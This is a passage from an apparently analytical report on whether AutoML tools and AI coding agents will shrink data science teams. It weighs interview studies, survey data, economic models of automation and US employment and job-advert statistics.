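Data preparation determined how fast the work went. An interviewee in education said that bringing data together took 40 to 50% of the team's time, and another said that preparing the data took a huge amount of code and the model only a tiny amount. Some ran a quick AutoML model on a half-finished table to find problems early, but they still had to join the tables themselves.

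Many interviewees worried about putting AutoML in untrained hands. A manager at a large retailer compared building models without understanding them to giving a loaded gun to a child, and wanted to restrict the software to data scientists who had shown they knew what they were doing. A manager in sports analytics was concerned about the cost of supervising less experienced colleagues to prevent silly mistakes. Others thought a data scientist might know what to do when a forecast started to go wrong after deployment, but an analyst would not. Untrained users' mistakes could include target leakage and badly chosen proxies, which specialists have also missed.

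A manager at a telecommunications company disagreed. Analysts there could quickly make their own small predictions. Colleagues with doctorates would make better ones, but they were almost always busy with bigger problems, so the choice was often between an adequate model and none. In those cases, non-specialists do work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they take none away from the data scientists.

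Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, reached a firmer conclusion from interviews with 16 AutoML users. They judged that complete automation was infeasible and people were indispensable, because users brought domain knowledge and could fill in what the software missed. The participants averaged ten years of programming experience and five of machine learning. While recruiting, the researchers found that many people with general machine learning experience did not know what AutoML was and mistook ordinary modelling for it.

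The users whom Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed in 2022 described three obstacles: they could not adapt the software enough, could not see how it reached its results, and worried about the privacy of their data. Their ways around these obstacles often took expertise:

- A researcher with little coding experience used a commercial service to recognise speech, and it kept turning "7 to 9" into "729". She could not adjust the service, so she asked the people in her study to say "7 to 9 in the morning".
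- A research manager said the hardest and most valuable step was turning an industry's knowledge into the model's objective, for instance what counts as a reasonable level of stock in a supply chain. This took long conversations with experts in the industry, and AutoML could not do it.
- A software engineer at a financial company compared AutoML's credit scores with those of an older, well-tested model and distrusted large differences. A company building its first model has nothing to compare it with.
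- A data scientist in healthcare found that one product reported only precision.

A non-specialist could go wrong on the last problem by looking only at precision. Suppose a model flags ten of the music company's 1,250 past customers and nine of them did cancel. Its precision is 90%, which looks excellent, but it has missed 91 of the 100 customers who cancelled. Someone with training would check how many it missed, but a beginner might not know to do so.

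Thirteen of the 19 users raised privacy concerns, and some companies forbade staff to upload any data to outside servers. This obstacle affects specialists as much as beginners. Other tasks are harder for beginners, such as reading the curves that show how a model's error changes during training.

These three sets of interviews covered 64 people, nearly all experienced. Every user Sun and colleagues interviewed, including the one marketing manager, had at least two years of machine learning experience. Most of the interview evidence about non-specialists is therefore the opinion of specialists and their managers. Data scientists have a stake in whether others can take over their work, and the software they described predates the current agents.

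### The precedent of self-service dashboards

Sceptics point out that vendors of dashboard software such as Tableau and Power BI made a similar promise in the 2010s, when they said business staff would answer their own questions without a data team. Joe Reis (2026), in *Are Data Teams Cooked?*, an essay in a newsletter for data professionals, argues that this never happened. He writes that enterprise-wide adoption stayed at around 25% for seven years, while departments built competing dashboards and the data team had to work out whose numbers were right.

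Reis credits the 25% to two research firms, BARC and Eckerson Group. It comes from *Strategies for Driving Adoption and Usage with BI and Analytics*, a white paper by the firms' founders, Eckerson and Bange (2022). They combined a late 2021 survey of 214 data and analytics leaders with BARC's larger annual surveys. They define adoption as the percentage of employees who actively use business intelligence (BI) tools, meaning reports and dashboards.

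| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average across companies | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Median company | 12.5% | 14.3% |

The average peaked at 25%, pulled up by a minority of heavy users. In the typical company, only about one employee in seven was an active user. The analyst Cindi Howson's earlier annual survey supports the general picture. About 24% of employees used BI tools in 2012, about the same as in 2005, according to TDWI (2013), which publishes research for data professionals. The two surveys used different methods, so the close match between their figures may be a coincidence.

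The low adoption figure is weaker evidence against self-service than it looks, because it counts people who use the tools themselves but not those who see a chart inside another program. In the same survey, 92% of respondents said that use of the tools had grown over five years, and 73% of those explaining the growth credited features that let people edit or write their own reports. BARC's *New Study Identifies Drivers of BI and Analytics Adoption in Companies Today* notes that software vendors, including Tableau, sponsored the study, but a low adoption figure was hardly in their interest.

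Adoption among all employees is also a poor measure of how much work moved away from the data team. In a company of 1,000 people with ten data specialists, an adoption rate of 25% means 250 users, who could produce far more reports than the specialists. Reis's point about conflicting dashboards is more relevant to who does the work, but it is based on professional experience, without figures.

The survey's list of barriers suggests where agents might do better than dashboards. Half of the respondents named a lack of training, 41% poor data, 36% budgets and 33% tools that were hard to use. An agent that takes questions in plain English removes much of the difficulty with training and tools, but it doesn't fix poor data. Reis gives the example of a revenue table that counts European refunds twice because of an unfinished change of payment system. A new agent would lack this information, which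 a few long-serving employees have.

### What non-specialists now do with agents

People outside software jobs already get useful work out of coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a language model to infer from each transcript the user's occupation, where possible, and whether the session had succeeded. People in software and data jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and people in other occupations in about 26%, counting only successes with firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. Data analysis and document writing together grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%.

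How well users understood the task mattered more than their occupation. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Expertise meant knowledge of the task rather than coding ability, so an accountant who had never used Python would rate as an expert if they told the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

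This supports McKinsey's claim, since most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject. But a churn model requires knowledge of both customers and model evaluation, and a marketing analyst who knows customers well may be a novice at testing a model on held-out data. The measure of success has a similar weakness, because a user who says they are pleased with a model that has data leakage would count as a verified success. Anthropic, which sells the agent, acknowledges that it could not observe whether anyone later used the results or what they were worth.

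Anthropic (2026) reports in *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* that its agent handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. At those rates, the agent would answer 950 of every 1,000 questions and get nearly 50 of those answers wrong. A typical question is how many active users a product has. Answering it is simpler than building a predictive model but still requires someone to define "active".

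The agent's accuracy depends on extensive work by specialists. On its own, the agent answered no more than 21% of the test questions correctly. It got more than 95% right once the data team had written instruction files, which tell it which tables to trust, which filters to apply and which mistakes to avoid. The team also reduced the number of competing tables and gave each definition a human owner. Definitions written by a language model produced worse results than a smaller set written by people. When nobody kept the instruction files up to date, accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% within a month. About nine in ten changes to the company's data models now include a change to an instruction file.

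Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, describe how the same company then put the agent into its chat program, where any employee can ask it questions. In one data channel it answered more than 75% of the questions posted over a month, usually within a minute or two. The data team also gave it instructions for forecasting, including to refuse if a series is too short or too noisy. Such instructions can let hundreds of colleagues apply a specialist's judgement that they could not have made themselves, as long as someone has foreseen the situation.

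Peng and Zhao warn that a person who sees a single number in a chat, without the charts that used to surround it, is likely to accept a confident wrong answer. The agent now notes where each number came from and how recent the data are, and the company requires a person to approve anything meant for its leaders. Anthropic says it still has no robust way to catch a wrong answer that looks plausible and that nobody questions.

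## Why saved hours may or may not mean smaller teams

If an agent halves the time that a churn model takes, a manager can run the same number of projects with fewer people or more projects with the same people. The claim that AutoML shrinks data science teams is a prediction that managers will mostly cut staff. It has four premises:

1. AutoML systems and agents do tasks that data scientists used to do.
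2. Those tasks filled much of the data scientists' working time.
3. Fewer data scientists, or people without their training, can do the rest.
4. Companies will not want enough extra models to use up the freed hours.

If all four hold, companies need smaller teams.

The first premise is true, but automation also creates tasks, such as writing the instruction files that Anthropic's data team maintains for its agent. The objections to the second are that choosing and training models takes only about a fifth of a data scientist's time and that people have to check what an agent produces. The objection to the third is that non-specialists can now get code written but often can't tell when the result is wrong. The fourth may be false because companies could order many more models if they were cheaper. All four premises can be partly true, so the size of each effect matters.

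### The arithmetic of headcount

The number of people a team needs is

$$\text{people} = \frac{\text{projects per year} \times \text{hours per project}}{\text{hours per worker per year}}$$

A company that runs 40 projects a year, each taking 500 hours, has 20,000 hours of work. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, it needs 12.5 people.

Suppose an agent that also speeds up data preparation cuts the time for a project by 47%, to about 267 hours. The same 40 projects would then need about 6.7 people. To keep all 12.5 people busy, the company would have to run 75 projects, 88% more than before. The required increase grows faster than the saving. A 20% saving requires 25% more projects, and an 80% saving requires 400% more.

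How many more projects a company wants depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by 1%. If cost is proportional to hours and the elasticity $\varepsilon$ stays constant, the number of projects grows by a factor of $c^{-\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is the new time per project divided by the old. Each project needs $c$ times as many hours, so headcount changes by a factor of $c^{1-\varepsilon}$. With $c$ at 0.533, the results are:

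| Elasticity of demand | Projects per year | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 103 | 17.1 |

An elasticity of 1 separates shrinking teams from growing ones only if labour is the whole cost. Projects also need computing, software licences and the time of the support desk that acts on the predictions. If these make up 40% of the original cost and stay the same, the 47% saving in hours lowers the cost of a project by only 28%. With an elasticity of 1, the team would then shrink from 12.5 people to about 9.3, and keeping it at 12.5 would take an elasticity of about 1.9.

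### What happened in industries that automated

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, asked why American makers of textiles, steel and cars hired more workers during decades in which each worker produced far more. Bessen's explanation has the same structure as the headcount formula. If one worker produces $A$ units at a wage of $w$, and competition pushes the price down to $p = w/A$, employment is

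$$L = \frac{D(p)}{A}$$

where $D(p)$ is the quantity that customers buy at that price. A 1% rise in output per worker then changes employment by about $\varepsilon - 1$ per cent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Bessen's rough estimates show the elasticity falling from one side of that line to the other in all three industries.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
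|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. But production jobs in broadwoven textiles later fell, from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, which Bessen attributes partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

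The elasticity falls because people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes, and as it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes and eventually curtains. Once they have all the cloth they want, a lower price hardly increases sales. The music company would similarly start with its churn model. At half the cost, it might also predict who would upgrade to a family plan, how many calls the support desk will get next week and which discounts keep customers. At a tenth of the cost, it might want a model for each country, and after that it could run out of decisions that a prediction would improve.

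Some companies are probably still at the early stage, such as the telecommunications firm whose specialists were too busy for the analysts' smaller problems. But demand for cotton took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic. If agents cut the cost of a model by 90% within a few years, a company could run out of worthwhile projects just as quickly, and a team that grew at first might then shrink.

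Bessen's reasoning applies only while people still do part of the work. If software does everything, extra demand creates no jobs. Complete automation has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. That is some reassurance for data scientists, but Bessen was writing when AI failed badly at many tasks that agents now handle.

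### Small savings and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Moving a task to machines has a displacement effect, because people lose the task, and a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises demand for people to do the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which displace workers but save little money.

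Suppose the 500-hour project costs $80 an hour, or $40,000 in total, and software takes over the 100 hours spent choosing and training models. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, whether the team shrinks depends heavily on the price of the software.

| | Software costs $7,000 per project | Software is almost free |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a project | $39,000 | $32,000 |
| Change in the number of projects | +4% | +40% |
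| Change in total hours of work | -17% | +12% |

Both versions do the same work, but the team shrinks with the expensive one and grows with the cheap one. AutoGluon is free apart from the computing time, so it is closer to the cheap version in the right-hand column. An agent that runs for days on costly hardware could be closer to the expensive version in the left-hand column.

The third effect in their account is reinstatement, in which new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. Data science is a recent example of such work. But new tasks do not always make up for lost ones. By their estimates, displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were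 0.70% and 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both effects indirectly, from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs do not explain, so other causes, such as weaker competition, could have affected the figures.

### Bottlenecks

The stages of the pipeline depend on each other, but the headcount formula treats an hour saved at any stage as equally useful. A well-tuned model is worthless if the customer table counts every family account four times. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who concluded from Michael Kremer's 1993 model of such problems that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

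*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. For example, suppose a data scientist spends ten hours on each of four tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it, with ten hours producing a quality of 1. The project is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 0.8, the data scientist can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three. That raises their quality to 1.33, and the project is worth 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9.

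The example overstates the benefit of extra hours, because each one usually helps less than the one before. But it shows why a manager might leave the saved hours in the project, where the data scientist could use them to check the joins or rethink the target. Hours per project would then fall by less than the software saves. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which add up the share of a job's tasks exposed to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their result is theoretical and depends on customers being willing to pay for the extra quality.

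The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. If an agent joins the tables, builds the features and tunes the model, a data scientist can check the result once at the end. If someone in marketing must decide halfway through what counts as a customer, the work changes hands twice more, and each time someone has to explain the agent's instructions and results. Gains therefore tend to come suddenly, once AI can do a long run of neighbouring steps well enough.

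The best measurement of a bottleneck comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared the two over the following months. The table shows the rise in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, ordered from the smallest unit of work to the largest. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposed change that awaits review, and a release is a published version of the software.

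| Measure | Tools that complete code as the developer types | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work on their own brings the total rise in commits to 180%, against 30% for releases. This comparison slightly overstates the bottleneck because Demirer and colleagues could not measure how these agents affected releases. Without the agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, still more than four times the rise in releases.

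If a manager used the 180% figure to measure productivity, a team of 12.5 developers would shrink to about 4.5 for the same work. If the manager used releases instead, the team would need about 9.6 people.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two are needed in fixed proportions, and above 1 a large amount of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, even unlimited output at the early stage raises output at the next stage by no more than a factor of

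$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution and $\theta$ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when its input rises by 1%. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, the limit is $0.5^{-1/3}$, or about 1.26. Free and unlimited code would raise finished output by 26%. The calculation holds human effort at the later stage constant, so a company can do better by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

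Customers may be another bottleneck. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Similarly, a company that builds 75 models instead of 40 could find that the support desk has no time to act on the extra 35. The demand in the headcount formula should therefore include only the models that people use.

The study has limits as evidence about data science teams. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of only about 23%. The data exclude in-house software, which is more like a company's churn model than a public app is. The effect of one agent, Claude Code, rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger language model in late 2025,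 so the figures will be out of date wherever current agents can review code as well as write it.

### Which part of the job is the expert part

The headcount formula also leaves out who is qualified to do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that this depends on whether automation removes a job's harder or easier tasks. They assume that anyone who holds a job must be able to do every task in it that software doesn't. Automating the hardest tasks therefore lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay, while automating the easiest tasks has the opposite effects.

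They illustrate this with two American clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, whose remaining work was mostly solving problems. Computers also took over checks and price calculations from inventory clerks, who were left with counting and stocking goods.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
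|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. The pattern held on average across 303 occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, whichever tasks they lost. Autor and Thompson also assume that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because companies had all the bookkeeping they needed.

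Tuning a model can be an easy task in one job and a hard one in another. For a data scientist who also designs experiments and looks for target leakage, tuning is routine, so automating it makes the remaining work harder on average. That would mean fewer data scientists with higher pay. For a marketing analyst, tuning may have been the main obstacle to building a model. Automating it could bring many analysts into modelling, as McKinsey expected, which would increase the number of people who build models but lower the pay for that skill. Both effects could occur in the same company.

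The prediction changes if companies can split the job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. Princeton's summary of a talk on this work gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle, a job whose tasks are costly to separate. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Yet radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Tuning is easy to separate from the rest of a data scientist's job, since it starts with a finished table and ends with a score. Cleaning is harder to separate, because people learn what the data mean while cleaning them.

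### Small teams and changing roles

A company usually cannot hire 6.7 people, and rounding to a whole number matters most in small teams. The table applies the 47% saving to teams of different sizes, assuming demand does not grow.

| People before | Work left, in full-time jobs | Smallest whole team | Reduction in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1.07 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 2.13 | 3 | 25% |
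| 12 | 6.40 | 7 | 42% |
| 50 | 26.67 | 27 | 46% |

Some staffing needs also stay the same however fast the projects go. Someone has to be on call when the nightly scoring fails, and someone else has to cover holidays. A bank that follows the US regulators' 2011 guidance needs a validator who did not build the model, so it needs at least two people. More models mean more upkeep. If each model stays in use for three years and needs 20 hours of attention a year, 40 new models a year will eventually take 1.5 people to maintain, and 75 will take 2.8.

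Part-time work and outside consultants soften these limits, and a team of one can still disappear if an engineer with an agent takes over the remaining half-job. Reis thinks an executive with an agent can do without a data team only in an early-stage start-up that never had one and whose data sit in a clean, isolated database. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also concludes from theory that staffing changes in jumps. In this theory, gradual improvements in technology mostly shift tasks between existing jobs, until the number of jobs changes and the company reorganises all at once. A small team may therefore look unaffected for years and then lose a post.

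Rounding to whole hires can also add jobs. A company with enough useful projects to justify only half a data scientist's salary may have employed none. If an agent doubles what one person can deliver, hiring one becomes worthwhile. The typical team could then be smaller while the profession grows.

The mix of roles can change even if the team's size does not. Suppose the music company employs 12 people and runs 40 projects a year. Agents then cut the data scientists' hours per project by about half and the data engineers' by a tenth. The machine learning engineers' hours per project stay the same. The company responds to the lower cost by running 60 projects a year.

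| Role | Hours per project before | People before | Hours per project after | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 280 | 7 | 133 | 5 |
| Data engineers | 120 | 3 | 107 | 4 |
| Machine learning engineers | 80 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| Total | 480 | 12 | 320 | 12 |

A count of data scientists would show a loss of 29%, and a count of the whole team would show no change.

The mix of experience can also change. Gans shows that a company may keep its most expert job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task. Reis sees this in data teams, where experienced staff now give AI the routine queries and test data that beginners once learned on. Reis warns of a shortage of experienced people in about five years. Bessen, Denk and Meng argue in *The Remainder Effect* (2022) that automation raises the return to skill on the remaining tasks, which gives companies another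 reason to prefer experienced staff.

AI tools can also shift work towards coding. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 187,489 developers, some of whom had free access to GitHub Copilot because they ranked just high enough on an internal GitHub list. Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, access raised coding's share of their activity by 5.4 percentage points and lowered project management's share by 10. Copilot then mostly suggested code as developers typed, so they did more of the work it helped with. Agents that write whole pipelines leave less typing to do, so they may not have the same effect.

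## What has happened to data science jobs

The number of data scientists in the United States rose by 63% between 2022 and 2025. AutoML was already on sale in 2022, and agents that write pipelines arrived during those years. However, employers have advertised fewer data and analytics jobs, and beginners have had more trouble finding work than experienced staff. Several other things changed in the same period, so these figures are weak evidence of AutoML's own effect.

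### A forecast about tasks

In January 2017 the research firm Gartner predicted that software would automate more than 40% of data science tasks by 2020. It also expected higher productivity and wider use of analytics by citizen data scientists, and it thought they would produce more advanced analysis than data scientists by 2019.

The limited evidence from around those dates does not fit the forecast well. Most of the people Wang, Liao and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had no automation, and only one of the people Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed resembled a citizen data scientist.

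The forecast is also hard to assess, because the percentage of tasks automated depends on how finely someone divides the job. Of the pipeline's eleven or so stages, current AutoML systems automate three, or 27%, and do part of the work in six more. Counting each of those six as half brings the total to 55%. Whether the forecast had come true by 2026 therefore depends on how one counts the partly automated stages. Like Gartner's figure, these percentages are not shares of working time.

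### The official count

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment in about 800 occupations and projects each one ten years ahead. The table shows its counts of data scientists and the projections based on them. The 2022 figures come from *National Employment Trends* on O*NET OnLine, a government database of occupations. The 2024 figures come from BLS's *Data Scientists*, the 2025 figures from BLS's *Fastest growing occupations*, and the 2023 figures from an earlier round of projections.

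| Year | Data scientists | Jobs added since the year before | Growth | BLS's projection for ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 168,900 | | | 228,200 |
| 2023 | 202,900 | 34,000 | 20% | 276,000 |
| 2024 | 245,900 | 43,000 | 21% | 328,300 |
| 2025 | 275,600 | 29,700 | 12% | 371,000 |

The older projections were much too low. In 2024, employment in the occupation passed the level BLS had expected for 2032, and by 2025 it had almost reached the level expected for 2033.

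Growth slowed in the latest year, both in percentage terms and in the number of jobs added, so a larger starting number doesn't explain it. The slowdown could be an early effect of automation or a result of weak hiring in general. BLS pools three years of survey answers for its estimates, so a sudden drop in hiring would show up late and look smaller than it was.

Part of the earlier growth may come from a change in how the government classifies jobs. The federal list of occupations had no separate entry for data scientists until its 2018 revision, and BLS fully adopted the new list in its 2021 estimates. It counted 113,300 data scientists that year, and its count rose 49% in 2022. Some of that rise may be due to employers and statisticians getting used to the new entry. The counts from 2022 onwards all use the same list, so the change cannot directly account for the 63% rise after that.

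Retitling is harder to rule out. According to O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists*, the official entry also covers business intelligence analysts, who mostly write reports and build dashboards, and clinical data managers. A company that retitles its analysts as data scientists may move them into the count from another occupation. Reclassifying about 6% of the roughly 1.7 million US software developers in 2024, a neighbouring occupation, would produce the entire increase of 106,700 between 2022 and 2025. There is no evidence of reclassification on that scale, but the count alone can't rule it out.

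Rising pay is some evidence that demand really grew. The median data scientist earned $112,590 in 2024 and $120,230 in 2025, a rise of 6.8%, while the median for all occupations rose by 3.0%. It would be surprising for pay and employment to rise together if software had been taking over data scientists' work faster than companies found new uses for that work. But the median can also rise because companies hire fewer beginners, so pay is not conclusive evidence either.

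Some other occupations exposed to AI did shrink. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported BLS data on 18 of them. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the healthcare boom, employment in the group fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service alone lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. However, Broady found in interim results published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that the occupations to which AI applies most gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024.

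### Projections to 2035

In its *Employment Projections* (2026), published on 27 August, BLS expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, almost the same as the 34% it had projected for 2024 to 2034. Only nurse practitioners and solar panel installers are projected to grow faster on its list. BLS expects growth of 3.5% for all jobs and 7.3% for computer and mathematical occupations.

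BLS attributes the growth in data scientist jobs to the increasing volume of data and the number of uses companies find for it. It also expects AI adoption to create jobs in computing and mathematics while holding down demand for clerks and customer service staff (*Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, 2026).

The projected growth of 34.6% over ten years is about 3% a year, a quarter of the rate in the latest year. BLS is therefore projecting a sharp slowdown, although its last few projections also predicted one and it came later than expected.

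The projection is weak evidence about automation because its method largely assumes the pace of technological change. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau extends past relationships into the future and assumes technology will progress at its historical pace. It adjusts for AI conservatively, and only where it finds convincing evidence. The bureau accepts that AI could speed up progress beyond that pace. The projection makes little allowance for the possibility that agents will automate data preparation as AutoML systems automated tuning.

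With the new projections, BLS also introduced a rating of how exposed each occupation is to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the procedure:

1. BLS took five existing measures. Three are theoretical and compare what AI can do with what the job requires. Two use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do.
2. It ranked all occupations on each measure, from 0 for the least exposed to almost 1 for the most.
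3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.85 and 0.75 would get 0.90 and 0.80.
4. A clustering program used the two medians to sort the occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

Data scientists write code and analyse data. Language models do both well, and people often use them for these tasks, so the occupation very probably belongs in one of the top two groups. Being in either group would not predict a loss of jobs. TechInformed, a trade publication, counts 206 occupations in the top group, and among these BLS projects a 5% fall in jobs for customer service representatives and a rise of nearly 4% for web developers.

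BLS warns against reading the groups as forecasts of employment, pay or worker replacement. The theoretical measures assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, before language models could write a whole pipeline. They also treat a job as a set of independent tasks, which leaves out the bottlenecks between stages.

### Fewer adverts

Job adverts respond faster than official counts. The index in Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker* compares the current number of adverts on Indeed, a large job site, with the number on 1 February 2020, after correcting for the season. A value of 100 means as many adverts as just before the pandemic, and 63 would mean 37% fewer. Indeed sorts adverts into sectors by job title.

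In June 2026, employers overall were advertising about as many jobs as before the pandemic, with the index for all jobs at 101.0 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). At the end of 2025, however, technology adverts were 34% below their February 2020 level, Indeed Hiring Lab reported. Adverts in data and analytics, the sector closest to data science, fell 13% in the year to the end of October 2025, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers.

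That sector includes both analysts and data scientists, who may have fared differently. Interview Query's *Indeed Data Shows Most Tech Hiring Collapsed* reports that adverts for data scientists rose by 15% over three years, using figures from Indeed's ranking of the best jobs for 2026. Interview Query sells interview preparation to people who want data jobs, so it has an interest in good news about them. A ranking of the best jobs also favours growing occupations.

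Both figures can still be right. Suppose adverts for data scientists make up a fifth of the sector's total and rise by 5% in a year. For the whole sector to fall by 13%, the other adverts must fall by 17.5%. If most of those are for analysts, software that answers routine questions about company data, like Anthropic's agent, is a more likely cause than AutoML, since most analysts build few predictive models that AutoML could take over.

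In the same ranking, advertised pay for data scientists fell by 3% over three years, while BLS found that pay rose for people in the job. A company can hold down its offers to new recruits while raising pay to keep its existing staff.

### How adverts can fall while jobs increase

Job adverts measure hiring, and much hiring replaces people who leave. BLS expects about 23,400 openings for data scientists a year between 2024 and 2034, of which only about 8,250 come from growth. The other 65% come from people who change occupation, retire or otherwise stop working. The BLS figure excludes moves between employers, which also create adverts.

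An example shows how strongly this affects adverts. Suppose an occupation has 200,000 jobs and adds 10,000 a year.

| | Many people change jobs | Few people change jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who leave their employer each year | 20% | 12% |
| Hires to replace them | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| Hires for new jobs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total hires | 50,000 | 34,000 |

Hiring can fall by 32% while the occupation grows as before, if fewer people resign and need replacing. Something like this has been happening across the American labour market. *Economic expansions don't die of old age; they're murdered* (Gioino, 2026) reports on an outlook from Indeed and Glassdoor, which estimated that workers are holding back from about 349,000 resignations a month. A fall in adverts for data scientists is therefore compatible with teams of constant size, though it is still bad for people looking for a job.

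### Beginners

People at the start of their careers depend on that hiring most. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, put the gap at 13%. It used records from the payroll company ADP and allowed for changes that affected a whole company, such as a bad year or higher borrowing costs.

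That makes it better evidence than a comparison of job adverts, because a company in trouble tends to cut both exposed and unexposed jobs. A shock that hits only some jobs within a company could still produce the gap. For example, a retailer might postpone software projects when interest rates rise but keep its shops staffed. The most exposed jobs also include software development and customer service, so the 19% is not an estimate for data science.

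Adverts show a similar split by experience. According to *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026), a summary of the Glassdoor and Indeed findings by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, adverts for senior jobs had risen by 19.2% since January 2025, while those for junior and mid-level jobs had each fallen by about 4%. These figures cover the whole economy.

If data science follows the same pattern, that would fit Reis's account, in which experienced staff give agents the routine work that beginners once learned on. It would also fit an ordinary weak job market, in which a manager who can hire one person instead of three picks the most experienced applicant. If the weak market were the cause, companies would hire beginners again once it recovered, but they would have no reason to if agents had taken over the beginners' tasks.

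### From an occupation to a team

These numbers don't measure team size. The number of data scientists in the country is the number of teams multiplied by their average size, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. If the average team had ten data scientists in 2022, the country's 168,900 data scientists would have made up about 16,900 teams.

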